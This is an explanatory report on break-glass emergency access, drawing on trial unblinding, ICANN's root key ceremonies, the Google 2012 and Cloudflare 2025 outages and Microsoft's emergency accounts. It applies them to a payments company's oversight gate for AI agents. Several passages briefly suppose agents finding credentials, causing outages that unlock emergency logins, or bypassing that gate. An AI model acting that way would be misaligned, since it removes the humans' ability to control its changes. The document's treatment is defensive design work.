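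The closest thing to data comes from a telephone service at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, which had been answering emergency calls about trials for over 20 years. Pharmafile's *Out-of-hour procedures for clinical trials* (2010), written by one of the trust's information scientists, reports that most emergency calls do not require a code break. The doctor often needs to know only which treatments the patient *might* be taking, since that may be enough to decide how to treat her or whether to stop the trial drug. The article gives no figures, and it recommends the kind of service the trust provides. Still, the claim is plausible, and it suggests that a person who answers the phone can prevent some unnecessary code breaks by talking through the possible treatments with the doctor.

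Applied Clinical Trials adds that investigators are "sometimes eager" to break the code when they think they see an emergency, and that telling them beforehand which side effects to expect can prevent these requests. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the review queue often takes half an hour on a Sunday is less likely to assume that a delay means it is broken.

Nobody can identify an abnormal rate of emergency unblinding without knowing the normal rate. Yu and colleagues would declare the blind invalid if more than 20% of the emergency envelopes were opened, which would have allowed six openings in their trial of 30 patients. Such a limit may protect the statistics, but it would not detect a single doctor who opened an envelope out of curiosity. *Efficacy and safety of Shengxian Yixin Granule for treating heart failure*, an August 2026 protocol, has a safety board review every unblinding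 and formally assess the blind if the rate is "unusually elevated" or differs markedly between the treatment groups. It leaves the board to judge what counts as unusual.

### Keeping the code on the ward, by telephone or online

The simplest arrangement is to keep the envelopes near the patients. *N-acetylcysteine as add-on to antidepressant medication in therapy refractory major depressive disorder*, a 2018 protocol, puts them in the ward's medication storage room, where anyone on the medical team can open one at any hour and must record the reason and the time. The doctor needs no telephone, password or permission, so is unlikely to be locked out while the patient is on that ward. The envelope is of little use if the patient collapses in another town. The record also depends on the opener's honesty, because nobody outside the ward learns of the opening when it happens.

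A telephone service deals with both problems. Patients carry a card with the phone number, which a doctor anywhere can call. Goebel, Shenker and colleagues (2014), in *Low-dose intravenous immunoglobulin treatment for complex regional pain syndrome (LIPS)*, tell staff to prefer a 24-hour service even in office hours, when the hospital pharmacist could answer, because the service keeps a full audit trail. It records the patient's number, the date, the reason and who broke the code, and the trial manager is told. The person who breaks the code therefore no longer writes the only record of doing so.

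Kassimatis and colleagues give the code-break envelopes to a telephone service, which accepts requests only from doctors. The service reports every request to the trials office on the next working day, even when it did not reveal the treatment. Unsuccessful requests are worth recording because several from one person may be the first sign that someone is trying to use emergency access for convenience.

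A telephone service adds delay and more things that can fail. If a doctor from outside the research team calls, Goebel and colleagues' service tries to reach the team to verify the request before it breaks the code. This guards against impostors, but at night the caller may have to wait for someone to wake up. The follow-up to the kidney trial, *Multicentre, multi-arm, double-blind randomised placebo-controlled dose-finding trial investigating the safety and Efficacy* (2025), gives more weight to speed and lets the treating doctor break the code "immediately and without delay". A telephone service also means more copies of the treatment records. In Goebel and colleagues' trial, an email with each patient's treatment goes to the telephone service and to the pharmacy, which prints and files it. Anyone who could read either mailbox could learn the treatments without opening an envelope.

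The acceptable delay depends on the drug. King's Health Partners' *KHP emergency out of hours code break or medical information* is a decision chart for trial organisers. It uses the scenario of a doctor in an emergency department at 3am on Christmas morning to help them decide whether a three-hour delay would be clinically acceptable or the trial needs an immediate service. Royal Papworth Hospital expects its sites to be able to unblind a patient within two hours in a medical emergency.

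Many newer trials use an online system to reveal a patient's treatment. *Code breaking*, from the company Sealed Envelope, describes two versions. In one, the investigator enters the patient's number and sees the treatment immediately. In the other, an intermediary enters the patient's details and the reason for the request, and the system sends the treatment only to the investigator. This involves a second person without showing them the treatment, which isn't possible when two people open an envelope together. Both versions need a working network and a valid login, and the second also needs an intermediary to be available.

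Abouhajar, Alcock and colleagues (2022) plan for these failures in *Acipimox in Mitochondrial Myopathy (AIMM)*. A medically qualified member of the trial team normally breaks the code through the electronic system. If the system is down, or no authorised person is available, the treating clinician can ask the hospital pharmacy for a sealed envelope. Staff then record the patient's number, who broke the code, when and why, and inform the sponsor and the trials unit as soon as possible. The two conditions match two of the payments company's problems, a failed login and an approver who does not answer.

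A paper fallback protects against lockout but brings back the weaknesses of paper. Somebody has to prepare, store and count an envelope for every patient, even though staff may never need one. The fallback is also an easy way to avoid the electronic log, since a person only has to claim that the system was down. The sponsor can check that claim against the system's record of outages if someone reports the opening promptly. The pharmacy also has to be reachable at night. *Study of montelukast in children with sickle cell disease (SMILES)* (2021) gives its on-call pharmacist a folder with the code and the trial team's mobile numbers, but only the chief investigator may decide to break the code.

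Whichever route a trial uses, staff use it so seldom that faults can go unnoticed. Pharmafile lists failure to test emergency procedures among inspectors' common major findings, along with having no clear procedure and not giving patients the contact details. It also suggests that, if the information is kept on site, organisers ask how long the on-call person will take to travel there, whether the security guards will let her in, and whether she knows the alarm code.

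Royal Papworth Hospital's *Code Break Testing Procedure* is a form for recording tests of a trial's code-break contact. The tester calls the number on file and marks a pass or fail for whether the contact could be reached and whether that person was authorised to break the code. The form has a space for a test patient, presumably so that the drill does not unblind a real one. The payments company could run the same drill with a dummy envelope and keep its real credential sealed.

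## Safes, witnesses and published records: the DNS root key

Trial organisers spread their envelopes over many wards and may not count them for years. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, keeps closer track of the DNS root key, one of its most sensitive secrets. It stores the key in two buildings and films every ceremony in which staff use it.

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a computer. Security extensions called DNSSEC let a resolver, the machine that looks up names for users, check a digital signature on each answer. These signatures form a chain, with the root key signing key (the root key) at the top. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes this key as the system's single trust anchor. The root key signs only other keys. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that staff usually use it four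 times a year, to sign the working keys that will sign the top level of the DNS for the next three months. A thief with the root key could sign his own working keys and forge answers that resolvers would accept, though he would still have to deliver them to his victims. If ICANN lost the key, the existing signatures would eventually expire, and resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting genuine answers.

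### Who can reach the key

The key sits inside hardware security modules, the kind of device that banks use to create PINs. ICANN's IANA staff keep modules in El Segundo, California, and at a replica site in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) puts several obstacles in front of them and gives each to different people:

| Obstacle | Who can pass it |
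|---|---|
| The ceremony room, and the caged safe room beyond it | The ceremony administrator together with an internal witness |
| The equipment safe, which holds the modules | Either of two people who know its combination |
| The credentials safe, which holds the deposit boxes | Either of two other people who know its combination |
| An officer's deposit box, which holds that officer's smart cards | The administrator's guard key together with the officer's own key |
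| The module itself | Three of the site's seven crypto officers, with their cards |

The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community and are not affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that holds the working keys. A signing ceremony also needs two internal witnesses, who attest that everyone followed the procedure, and a system administrator in case equipment fails. Together with the ceremony administrator, one person for each safe and three officers, they make up a minimum of nine people.

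The deposit boxes and the ceremony room are under dual control, and no one may stay in the room alone. The officers' cards follow an *m*-of-*n* threshold scheme, in which any three of the seven holders are enough. If every module fails, ICANN needs five of seven other people to recover the key from its encrypted backup. Each of them keeps a share of the backup's master key in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the same threshold for recovery.

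Cryptographers can split a secret so that fewer than *m* shares reveal nothing about it. For *m* = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one share doesn't narrow down the secret. Larger values of *m* need a curve with more bends.

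With a threshold of *m* out of *n* holders, a thief must corrupt *m* of them, and the organisation is locked out once *n* − *m* + 1 are unavailable. The next table also shows the chance of reaching enough holders if each independently answers the phone half the time, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Arrangement | Holders a thief needs | Absences that cause lockout | Chance of reaching enough |
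|---|---|---|---|
| One named engineer | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two named people, both required | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 81% |
| Any 3 of 7 (crypto officers) | 3 | 5 | 77% |
| Any 5 of 7 (recovery shares) | 5 | 3 | 23% |

If the payments company wants two people to open its envelope, it should therefore let any two of five holders do it. Misuse would still take two people, and finding two available holders at night would be much easier than reaching a fixed pair. However, the extra holders give a dishonest engineer more colleagues to approach. The calculation is too optimistic when one cause keeps all the holders away at once, such as a holiday or, as ICANN discovered, a pandemic.

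### A ceremony from start to finish

The operator prepares a script in advance, and the ceremony then goes roughly as follows:

1. Verisign sends a file with the working keys for the next quarter. IANA staff compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel such as a phone call.
2. Staff open both safes and take the module and the officers' cards to the ceremony room in their tamper-evident bags.
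3. They start a laptop from a disc that nobody can write to, connect it to the module, and activate the module with the officers' cards.
4. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the fingerprint aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker. Alternatively, the software checks that the file follows from the previous quarter's.
5. The module signs a set of keys for each of the nine ten-day periods in the quarter. Staff copy the results to portable media and deactivate the module.
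6. Before anyone leaves, staff put the equipment and cards into signed and sealed bags and return them to the safes.

The procedure is most explicit about serial numbers when new equipment arrives or a recovery share changes hands. Staff compare the numbers on a new module and its bag with those the manufacturer sent separately. They log the number of the bag in which they store the module, and check both against the records before first use. When a recovery share changes hands, the administrator and a witness check the bag's number together, and the new holder examines the bag for tampering. Practised attackers can open most seals without leaving a trace. Here, they would also have to get past the safes and either reseal the original bag or forge one with the right number.

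The script also becomes the record of the ceremony. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) shows a script with witnesses' initials and the time written beside the steps. In an early ICANN script, participants also print their name and citizenship on the witness's copy at the end, and sign and date it.

Anyone can download most of this afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, the copy annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, the signing log and a copy of the laptop's operating system. It also includes a certificate that the critical components of two old modules were destroyed. Members of the public can compare the two scripts to look for departures from the plan.

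### The lock failure of February 2020

IANA had scheduled its fortieth ceremony for 1pm on Wednesday 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, when some participants had already flown in, staff doing routine maintenance found that they could not open one of the two safes. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) reports that one of the locking mechanisms would not retract.

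That evening Kim Davies, who runs IANA, announced the postponement on a public mailing list. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, mentioned moving the ceremony to Culpeper if the repair took too long, which would have required different crypto officers, since nobody may serve at both sites. IANA said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault did not threaten the contents of the safe. The lock had failed closed, which kept out thieves but also the people authorized to open the safe.

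Staff spent the evening reviewing their options with experts and contractors. The next day they briefed the community representatives, who include the crypto officers, on the fault and the proposed repair. Davies (2020), in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, says the meeting "developed a plan for moving forward", with work to start on Friday. People outside ICANN had therefore discussed the plan before anyone drilled. The 2022 edition of the procedure requires the administrator to consult the internal witness before deciding how to handle an unplanned event during a ceremony, and it treats every exception as an incident. If a safe has to be forced open because its combination is lost, the administrator and a witness attend, verify the contents, sign the logs and have the lock repaired or replaced.

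The drilling took much longer than planned. The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith spent two full working days lying on the floor. IANA had to abandon a 10am start on Saturday. Just after 2pm, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) records that the ceremony started at 5pm that day, 76 hours late.

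The same page lists an "administrative ceremony" on that Friday and Saturday, with its own annotated script. The dates match the repair, so this is almost certainly the record of it. Footage from three cameras totals about 23 gigabytes, compared with less than 3 for the key ceremony itself. IANA announced the publication of the materials three weeks later.

No internet user was affected, because the keys being signed were for April to June and the ceremony still took place 46 days before anyone needed them. Google's engineers also had trouble with a safe in 2012, but the service they were trying to restore was already down.

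### The pandemic and the written emergency plan

Ten weeks later the safes worked, but most of the people needed for the ceremony could not travel. Domain Incite (2020) explains that without another ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and kept attendance to a minimum. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that staff stood in for four community representatives, who had sent in the keys to their deposit boxes. The ceremony was to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that the next one could be held later. The Register reports that ICANN's board approved the plan.

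This was a large concession because three officers' cards are enough to activate a module. Holding four officers' keys, ICANN could have used the root key without any outsider present. The public broadcast and the records were the main remaining check, which would only have revealed misuse afterwards.

ICANN wrote the exception down before using it. According to the change log in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), a scenario for an "extended signing period" was added on 7 April 2020, sixteen days before the ceremony. A revision that November specified which managers must approve such a plan and added a step for storing the extra signatures securely. ICANN says attendance later became remote-only for a time, and the August 2026 ceremony had participants in the room again.

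The disaster procedure is closer to a break-glass procedure than the quarterly ceremony is. If too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire, staff may drill the deposit boxes. If both sites are unusable, they may create a temporary key in a module elsewhere. These plans drop the requirements for particular people, rooms and locks, but in every scenario except the extended signing period, staff must still film the event and create signed attestations. Filming is usually still possible when an emergency prevents staff from finding three officers.

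Even the emergency plan is slow by the standards of a payments outage. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) allows 48 hours to produce an interim key and requires at least 30 days' notice before resolvers have to rely on the new one. ICANN can wait this long because at least 33 days of signatures should remain when a ceremony reveals that the key is lost.

### Replacing the key in October 2026

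ICANN first replaced the root key in 2018 and has now replaced it again. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that staff generated the new key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. They plan to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch to the new key had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large disruption in the first days. It mentions an administrator whose email piled up because older servers could no longer look up signed domains, and a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

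IANA wants a new key to spend about two years on standby, partly so that it can take over early if something happens to the current one. The payments company could likewise register a spare envelope's credential in advance. This would be far easier for the company than for IANA, because only the company's own gate needs to accept the credential.

### Using a ceremony for an emergency credential

The quarterly ceremony would be too slow for opening a break-glass envelope. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* schedules three hours for the February 2025 ceremony, and participants know the date well in advance. The witnesses also have an easier task than they would in an emergency, because they check that people follow a script. Someone watching the payments engineer would have to judge whether an unfamiliar repair was justified, probably with customers already complaining.

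But the company is in no hurry when it creates the credential and seals the envelope, so most of the ceremony suits that step and cannot cause a lockout there. Two people could follow a short script, generate the password on a machine with no network connection, seal it, read the bag's serial number to each other and sign the log. They could film the sealing as long as the password stays out of view. One person could then open the envelope in a minute, with a witness on the phone if one answers.

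The officers activate a module that uses the root key for them, so they never learn the key and can't copy it. This protection is hard to reproduce with paper, because whoever opens an envelope learns the password inside.

ICANN prepares signatures while everyone is available, so the system keeps running when they are not. A company could use the same approach to need the envelope less often. It could have its gate approve in advance the rollback of a payment server to its last working configuration. In the payments outage, such a rollback might have removed the bad file without any bypass.

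Regular use can also reveal faults before an emergency. IANA's staff discovered the jammed lock because they had work to do in the facility the day before a ceremony. If the payments company leaves its envelope untouched in a safe for a year, it may not discover a jammed lock until it needs the envelope in an emergency. Regular inspections of the envelope would also test the lock, and the spare envelope should be behind a different lock.

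Publication is the easiest part to copy, at least in a reduced form. ICANN publishes its records publicly because strangers have to trust the key. The payments company could send every engineer and a senior manager outside the team a short notice of each opening, with the user's name, the reason she gave beforehand and the changes she made. An engineer who used the credential just to avoid the review queue would then have to explain that to her colleagues.

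There is little direct evidence on how much publication deters misuse. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, a run that must include 2020 if the audits are annual. That is good evidence that staff follow their procedures, but they might have followed them just as carefully if nothing had been published. Publication also deters only if somebody looks at the records, and few people will watch two days of a locksmith drilling a safe, whereas a notice of a few lines is more likely to be read.

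## Emergency access that failed when needed: Google in 2012 and Cloudflare in 2025

In 2020, a mechanical fault jammed the lock on IANA's safe. In 2012, Google's engineers could not open a working safe because they had stored its combination in the system they were trying to restart. Cloudflare's engineers lost time in two outages in 2025 because the company's own security tools kept them from the controls they needed. Both companies had prepared for emergencies, but their preparations contained a circular dependency. Such a dependency is hard to notice in advance because the recovery path works as long as the systems it relies on are running.

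### The password manager and the power drill

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's 2012 outage in its first chapter. Google employees kept shared passwords for outside services in an internal password manager, which the company had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. One of these passwords was for the guest WiFi on the buses between Google's campuses in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 27 September 2012 the transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the WiFi password had changed, and the password manager received far more traffic than it could handle. Its main copy stopped responding, so the load balancer, which distributes requests between servers, sent the traffic to the second copy, which promptly failed too.

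The engineer on call had never repaired the password manager. Few people could have, since it had run for five years without an outage and Google supported it only on a best-effort basis. The engineer tried to restart it without knowing that a restart needed a smart card for a hardware security module. Google kept these cards in safes at several offices. A colleague in Australia went to fetch one but could not open the safe, because the combination was stored in the password manager.

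Another colleague, in California, had memorised the combination of the safe there and took out a card, but the service still would not start. The engineers in Australia then spent an hour opening their safe with a power drill, but the cards inside produced the same error message. It took the team another hour to realise that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card had been inserted correctly. They turned the card over, and the service restarted.

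The trouble with the card reader delayed recovery more than the locked safe in Australia did. If the engineer in California had inserted the card correctly, the outage would have ended before anyone in Australia started drilling. Keeping the combination on paper would have spared the safe, but the team would still have been puzzled by the reader. The California card was available only because one colleague remembered the combination to the safe there. If that colleague had been on holiday, the team might have had to wait for the drilling to get any card.

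Google had two copies of the password manager, but the same flood of requests overwhelmed both. It also had cards in several offices, but the Australian office couldn't look up the combination to its safe because the password manager had failed everywhere. The payments company could make the same mistake with its spare envelope. Two envelopes in two safes protect against a fire or a jammed lock, but the engineer can't get to either one during an outage if both combinations are stored only in the password manager, where a tidy administrator would put them.

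### Google's rules for break-glass access

A later chapter of the same book has general rules. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, plan for a bad update that makes the authorisation system wrongly refuse access to large numbers of people, including those who would have to repair it. They give four guidelines:

- Only a highly restricted group should be able to use the mechanism, generally the site reliability engineers, who are responsible for keeping the service running.
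- For access to the internal network, it should work only from "panic rooms", particular places with extra physical security.
- Someone should closely monitor every use.
- The teams responsible for live services should test it regularly.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the panic room is unusual for Google. The company normally grants no privileges for being inside its network and checks the user and device behind every request. With the panic room, it falls back on trusting people because of where they are. This makes sense if the system that checks users and devices has failed, since a locked door can still provide some access control. A physical room is also useful to a company that runs AI agents, because an agent that might find a password in a file cannot enter the room. The agent could still cause trouble if someone had left a connected machine running inside.

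Monitoring is harder than the guideline implies. If the emergency credential opens an interactive session, in which the user can type any command, the log may show only that the session began. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record what people type. Even a complete transcript can be hard to read afterwards. Barrett and colleagues prefer small functions that each do one thing, because the log entry then describes the whole action. For the payments company, this favours a credential that releases one named change from the queue over one that gives the engineer free use of the server.

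They also suggest that a team review the past week's break-glass uses at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening something she does not need. The review can also find an innocent cause, since repeated use for the same task often means that the normal system lacks a safe way to do it. Google publishes no figures on how often its engineers break the glass, so the advice is based on the company's experience, which includes having to drill open its own safe, and not on measurements.

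### Cloudflare's engineers and customers lose access

Cloudflare sells tools that check people's identities before letting them into a company's internal systems, and it uses these tools to protect its own. On 18 November 2025 its network suffered serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network almost at once. Cloudflare concedes in *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from later that December, that it took too long to end them.

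Cloudflare says that in both outages its security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair. It also says that some internal systems that others depended on had gone down with the network. Cloudflare still thinks it is right to put all its tools behind strict access checks, because the checks protect customers' data. It does not estimate how much the checks prolonged the outages, so outsiders cannot tell.

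Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem in November. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile went down in the outage. Customers could still change their settings if they were already logged in or held a service token that let their software connect directly. Everyone else was locked out when they most needed to make changes.

Turnstile was an extra check at login, separate from the password check. A company can easily overlook such checks when it lists what its emergency access depends on. The payments company's approval screen may have several, perhaps including one from an outside supplier. If one of them failed to load, the company's engineer could be locked out despite having a valid password and the right to approve the repair.

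### Backup routes to 18 services

Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished its repairs. Previously, only "a handful of people" could use its break-glass routes, which reached only some of the tools. The company reviewed the tools that engineers need to see what is happening, find a fault and change the live network. It then built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 participants.

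Starting from the tools was sensible. A company that starts from the credential tends to check whether the password works, but an engineer in an outage also needs logs, a way to send the change, and a way to see whether it helped. The payments engineer's credential would be of little use if the proposed repair were visible only in an application that had also failed.

Cloudflare's decision to give more people access may conflict less than it seems with the advice in Google's book to restrict it. A site reliability team takes turns on call, so the group that Barrett and colleagues have in mind is probably larger than a few senior managers and includes whoever is on duty. Cloudflare does not say how many people can now use the backup routes, and people can take part in a drill without holding a credential. Still, Google's rule guards mainly against misuse, while Cloudflare was worried about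 lockout, having just been through something close to one.

The December outage shows how little time there may be to use emergency credentials. If only three directors hold them, and it takes 25 minutes to wake one and get her to a keyboard, a 25-minute outage will be over before she can act. At the payments company, the natural holders are the on-call engineers. They are also the most tempted to skip the review queue, so giving them access makes the alerts and the weekly review more important.

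It is uncertain whether the new routes would work in another real outage. Cloudflare says it has completed the work that would have avoided both outages, but that claim is based largely on safer ways of releasing changes. The evidence for the access routes is the drill, and the company gives no results from it, such as how many engineers got in or how long they took.

### Emergency administrator accounts

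Most companies do not build their own login systems, so their version of the problem is losing control of one that they rent. The usual precaution is an emergency administrator account, a spare account with full powers that staff use only when normal administrators cannot get in. Microsoft has detailed guidance on these accounts for Entra ID, its service for managing employees' logins:

| Matter | Microsoft's advice | What it protects against |
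|---|---|---|
| Number | At least two accounts | Loss of one account or its key |
| Login | Accounts that exist only in Microsoft's cloud, with no link to the company's own login servers | Failure of those servers |
| Proof of identity | A physical security key or a certificate, different from what administrators normally use | A fault in the normal method, such as a phone network outage |
| Powers | A full administrator role that is always active | Failure of the process for activating a role |
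| Sign-in rules | Exemption from any rule that could block the account | A rule that demands something unavailable in the emergency |
| Storage | Fireproof safes in separate, secure places | Fire or theft at one site |
| Alerts | A notice to other administrators at every sign-in | Use that nobody authorised |
| Tests | At least every 90 days, and after relevant staff changes | Faults that nobody has noticed |

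Several of these entries remove a dependency, and the entry on sign-in rules does so by removing a protection. A company might normally let administrators sign in only from approved laptops. If the system that approves laptops fails, that rule could also block the emergency account, so Microsoft exempts the account and relies on the physical key and the alerts. Microsoft also wants staff to use a designated secure workstation, but the sign-in rules may not enforce this because of the exemption.

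Companies can also delete an emergency account by mistake. They routinely delete accounts that nobody has used for months, and an emergency account looks like one of these. Microsoft therefore says that the account's key and device should not expire or be subject to automatic clean-up. A company that lets AI agents clean up its systems would need to give them the same instruction or, preferably, no power to delete the account.

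Microsoft's pages differ on multifactor authentication for emergency accounts, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A workshop guide, *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, recommends exempting at least one account. The main guidance tells companies to choose a security key or certificate because these satisfy Microsoft's mandatory multifactor requirements. An account with only a password might therefore fail at login, so the main guidance looks safer to follow. The workshop guide also tells staff to replace the credentials every 90 days, which is compatible with a key that never expires by itself, provided somebody remembers to replace it.

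Microsoft first recommends shared emergency accounts, which belong to no individual and have credentials that several administrators can reach. It also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes people more accountable and lets them work from elsewhere. The sign-in log for a shared account records only that someone used it, so the company has to learn the person's name from the log at the safe.

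After an alert, a review team establishes whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. It then examines what the person did with the account, because an engineer who signed in for a good reason might fix the outage and then use the access to make other changes.

These accounts depend on Microsoft's cloud, so they don't help the payments company if Entra ID itself is down. They also give the user far more power than she needs to get past a broken login. An administrator who can assign any role could make herself an approver of the agents' changes, or perhaps alter the oversight gate's settings. The company should treat each sign-in with one of these accounts as a possible bypass of the gate, even if the engineer was only trying to reach the approval screen.

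### The case against standing accounts

A break-glass account is an obvious thing to steal because it can do anything, is exempt from the usual rules and sits unused for most of the year. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* compares a badly managed one to an unmonitored back door. A thief normally has to break into an ordinary account, gain more powers and move from one machine to another, but with a break-glass account he can skip all of that. KBI.Media's *Break Glass Accounts* calls such accounts controversial and says even emergency access should carry the fewest powers possible and be continuously monitored.

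The argument is stronger because the account is so rarely needed. If a company has one four-hour emergency in a year, a thief could steal the account during the other 8,756 hours, when nobody needs it. This suggests replacing the standing account with temporary access. An engineer would request powers when she needed them, two or three colleagues would approve, and the powers would expire after an hour, leaving no powerful account to steal between emergencies.

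But the approval depends on something that may itself have failed. Microsoft describes how this can happen in its own product, Entra ID. A company can make an administrator "eligible" for a role, so that she has to activate it before use and may need someone's approval. If the company has not chosen any approvers, administrators whose roles are already active become the approvers by default. A company that has followed the objection to its conclusion has no administrators with active roles. Every administrator then needs an approval that no administrator can give, and the company is locked out even though no machine has broken.

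An outage elsewhere can have the same effect. Activating a role may require a second proof of identity, and if all the administrators registered only for phone calls and text messages, none of them can activate a role when the mobile network fails. Cloudflare's engineers would probably have had a similar problem, because their tools were behind the company's own access checks, and an approval tool would presumably have been there too. Microsoft doesn't report how often companies lock themselves out in these ways, but the mechanism is clear enough that a company cannot rely on temporary access alone.

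A second approver also protects less than the objection assumes. Barrett and colleagues think approval from several people can work well as a break-glass mechanism for unusual actions, but they point out that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager standing over her desk. An attacker who can take over one company laptop may also be able to take over the approver's, since the two are usually the same kind. For very risky operations, they suggest that the user confirm the request on a separate, well-protected phone. The phone makes the attack harder, but it is also one more device that has to work during an emergency.

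Oracle describes a manual scheme that needs three people acting together but no online approval. An encrypted emergency key is kept in a protected store. One person has the password to the store and takes the key out, another has the password that decrypts it, and a third controls the machine that holds the store. They replace the key afterwards. The scheme leaves a thief much less to steal, but it can cause a lockout if any one of the three is unavailable.

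The objection is right about everyday work, where temporary powers that require approval should replace permanent ones. Temporary powers also work in many emergencies, such as when a manager is absent or an unrelated system fails. The standing credential is for the remaining emergencies, when the approval system is down or nobody is available to approve a request. The company can make that credential less attractive by limiting what it does and when it works.

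### A credential that works only during an outage

Apache SkyWalking, an open-source tool for monitoring software, has an emergency login that works only while the normal user directory is unreachable. The software checks this condition itself, so at other times neither a thief with the stolen password nor an employee who thinks her task is urgent can use the login.

An automatic test of the directory partly avoids the trade-off between letting engineers use the credential for convenience and locking them out in an emergency, because it can take seconds and so hardly delays an honest engineer. The payments company could use software that activates the credential only when both of its written conditions for a bypass hold: the gate has been down for some minutes, and customers cannot pay.

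The weakness is that a system can fail while still appearing to work. The bad update in Google's book leaves the authorisation system running but refusing the wrong people. *By any other CNAME*, Millikin's blog post about naming computers, describes a new employee whose workstation was named "ldap" after his or her initials. Many machines used that short name to reach the company's directory, so they began contacting the workstation instead, and almost everything broke. A test that checked only whether some machine responded to "ldap" might have passed and kept the emergency login disabled.

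A better test would check that a dummy account can log in. The payments company could similarly send its gate a harmless change that the gate should always approve. But no simple test will show that the gate has wrongly blocked one urgent repair while handling everything else correctly, so that case would need a separate route.

The condition also gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage. A thief who has the password can flood the directory with traffic until it stops responding, then log in. This takes two successful attacks instead of one, which is an improvement but not a complete defence. On an AI platform, the company's own agents may also be able to cause an outage, since an agent that repairs servers might restart the gate or cut its network connection. The test should therefore run on a machine that the agents cannot change, and an alert should go out as soon as the credential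 becomes active, before anyone uses it.

Designers also have to decide how long to keep an emergency session open if the directory recovers halfway through a repair. Ending it immediately could leave a server half configured, but leaving it open indefinitely would allow lasting access after a short outage. A fixed limit of perhaps half an hour is a reasonable compromise, although the right length depends on how long repairs usually take.

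### Drills

Nobody at Google needed to restart the password manager for five years, so nobody learned which way up the card went. A yearly restart would probably have revealed both that and the problem with the combination. It would have had to be a full restart, because an inspector who only opened the safe and counted the cards would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft therefore advises staff to sign in with the emergency account and carry out an administrative task, not just check that the key is in the safe. They should tell the security monitoring team that a test is under way, then check that the alerts go off. If the account uses a device for its second proof of identity, the device should be able to connect by two routes that would not fail together, such as the office WiFi and a mobile network. Staff should also update the list of authorised people, and change the safe's combination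 regularly and whenever someone who knows it leaves.

Cloudflare uses automation to keep its backup routes working and drills to keep its engineers familiar with them. A script can test the emergency login every night, but it will not detect that the instructions are on a website behind the normal login, or that the person on call has never heard of the backup route. A drill will reveal these problems if the participants have to work without the systems that are supposed to be down. The payments company could bar its engineer from the password manager, the internal website and the staff chat during the exercise, and have her start with only what she would have at home at three in the morning.

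A credential that works only during an outage is awkward to test, because the company has to create the outage. It can do this on a copy of the platform, or by cutting one test server's connection to the directory. The test should check that the credential works during the outage and fails while the directory is working, since that restriction is its main protection.

Millikin recalls that Google's disaster tests used outlandish premises, for example that aliens had invaded and the company had lost all contact with California. For a complete failure of the internal naming system, the procedure involved taking a laptop into the panic room. The post credits these regular tests with the good outcome of the "ldap" mishap. Losing contact with California would have mattered in 2012, because the colleague who remembered the combination worked there.

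## Overrides in hospitals: patient records and drug cabinets

Google and Cloudflare needed their emergency access so rarely that its faults stayed hidden until an outage. Hospital staff, by contrast, override computer controls so often that the log of a genuine emergency can look much like that of an ordinary shift. One kind of override lets an employee open a patient's record that the system would otherwise block. Another releases a drug from a locked cabinet before a pharmacist has checked the order.

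### Breaking the glass on a patient's record

Hospital record systems usually grant access by role, so a nurse on a heart ward can read the files of patients on that ward. But hospitals cannot predict every patient's route through the building. If a heart patient collapses in the X-ray department, the doctor treating him may not have access to his file. She can then "break the glass". The system warns her that she is outside her normal access and asks for a reason. Once she gives one, the record opens immediately, and the system logs the access for later review. Nobody has to approve the request, so she can open the record even if no colleague is available.

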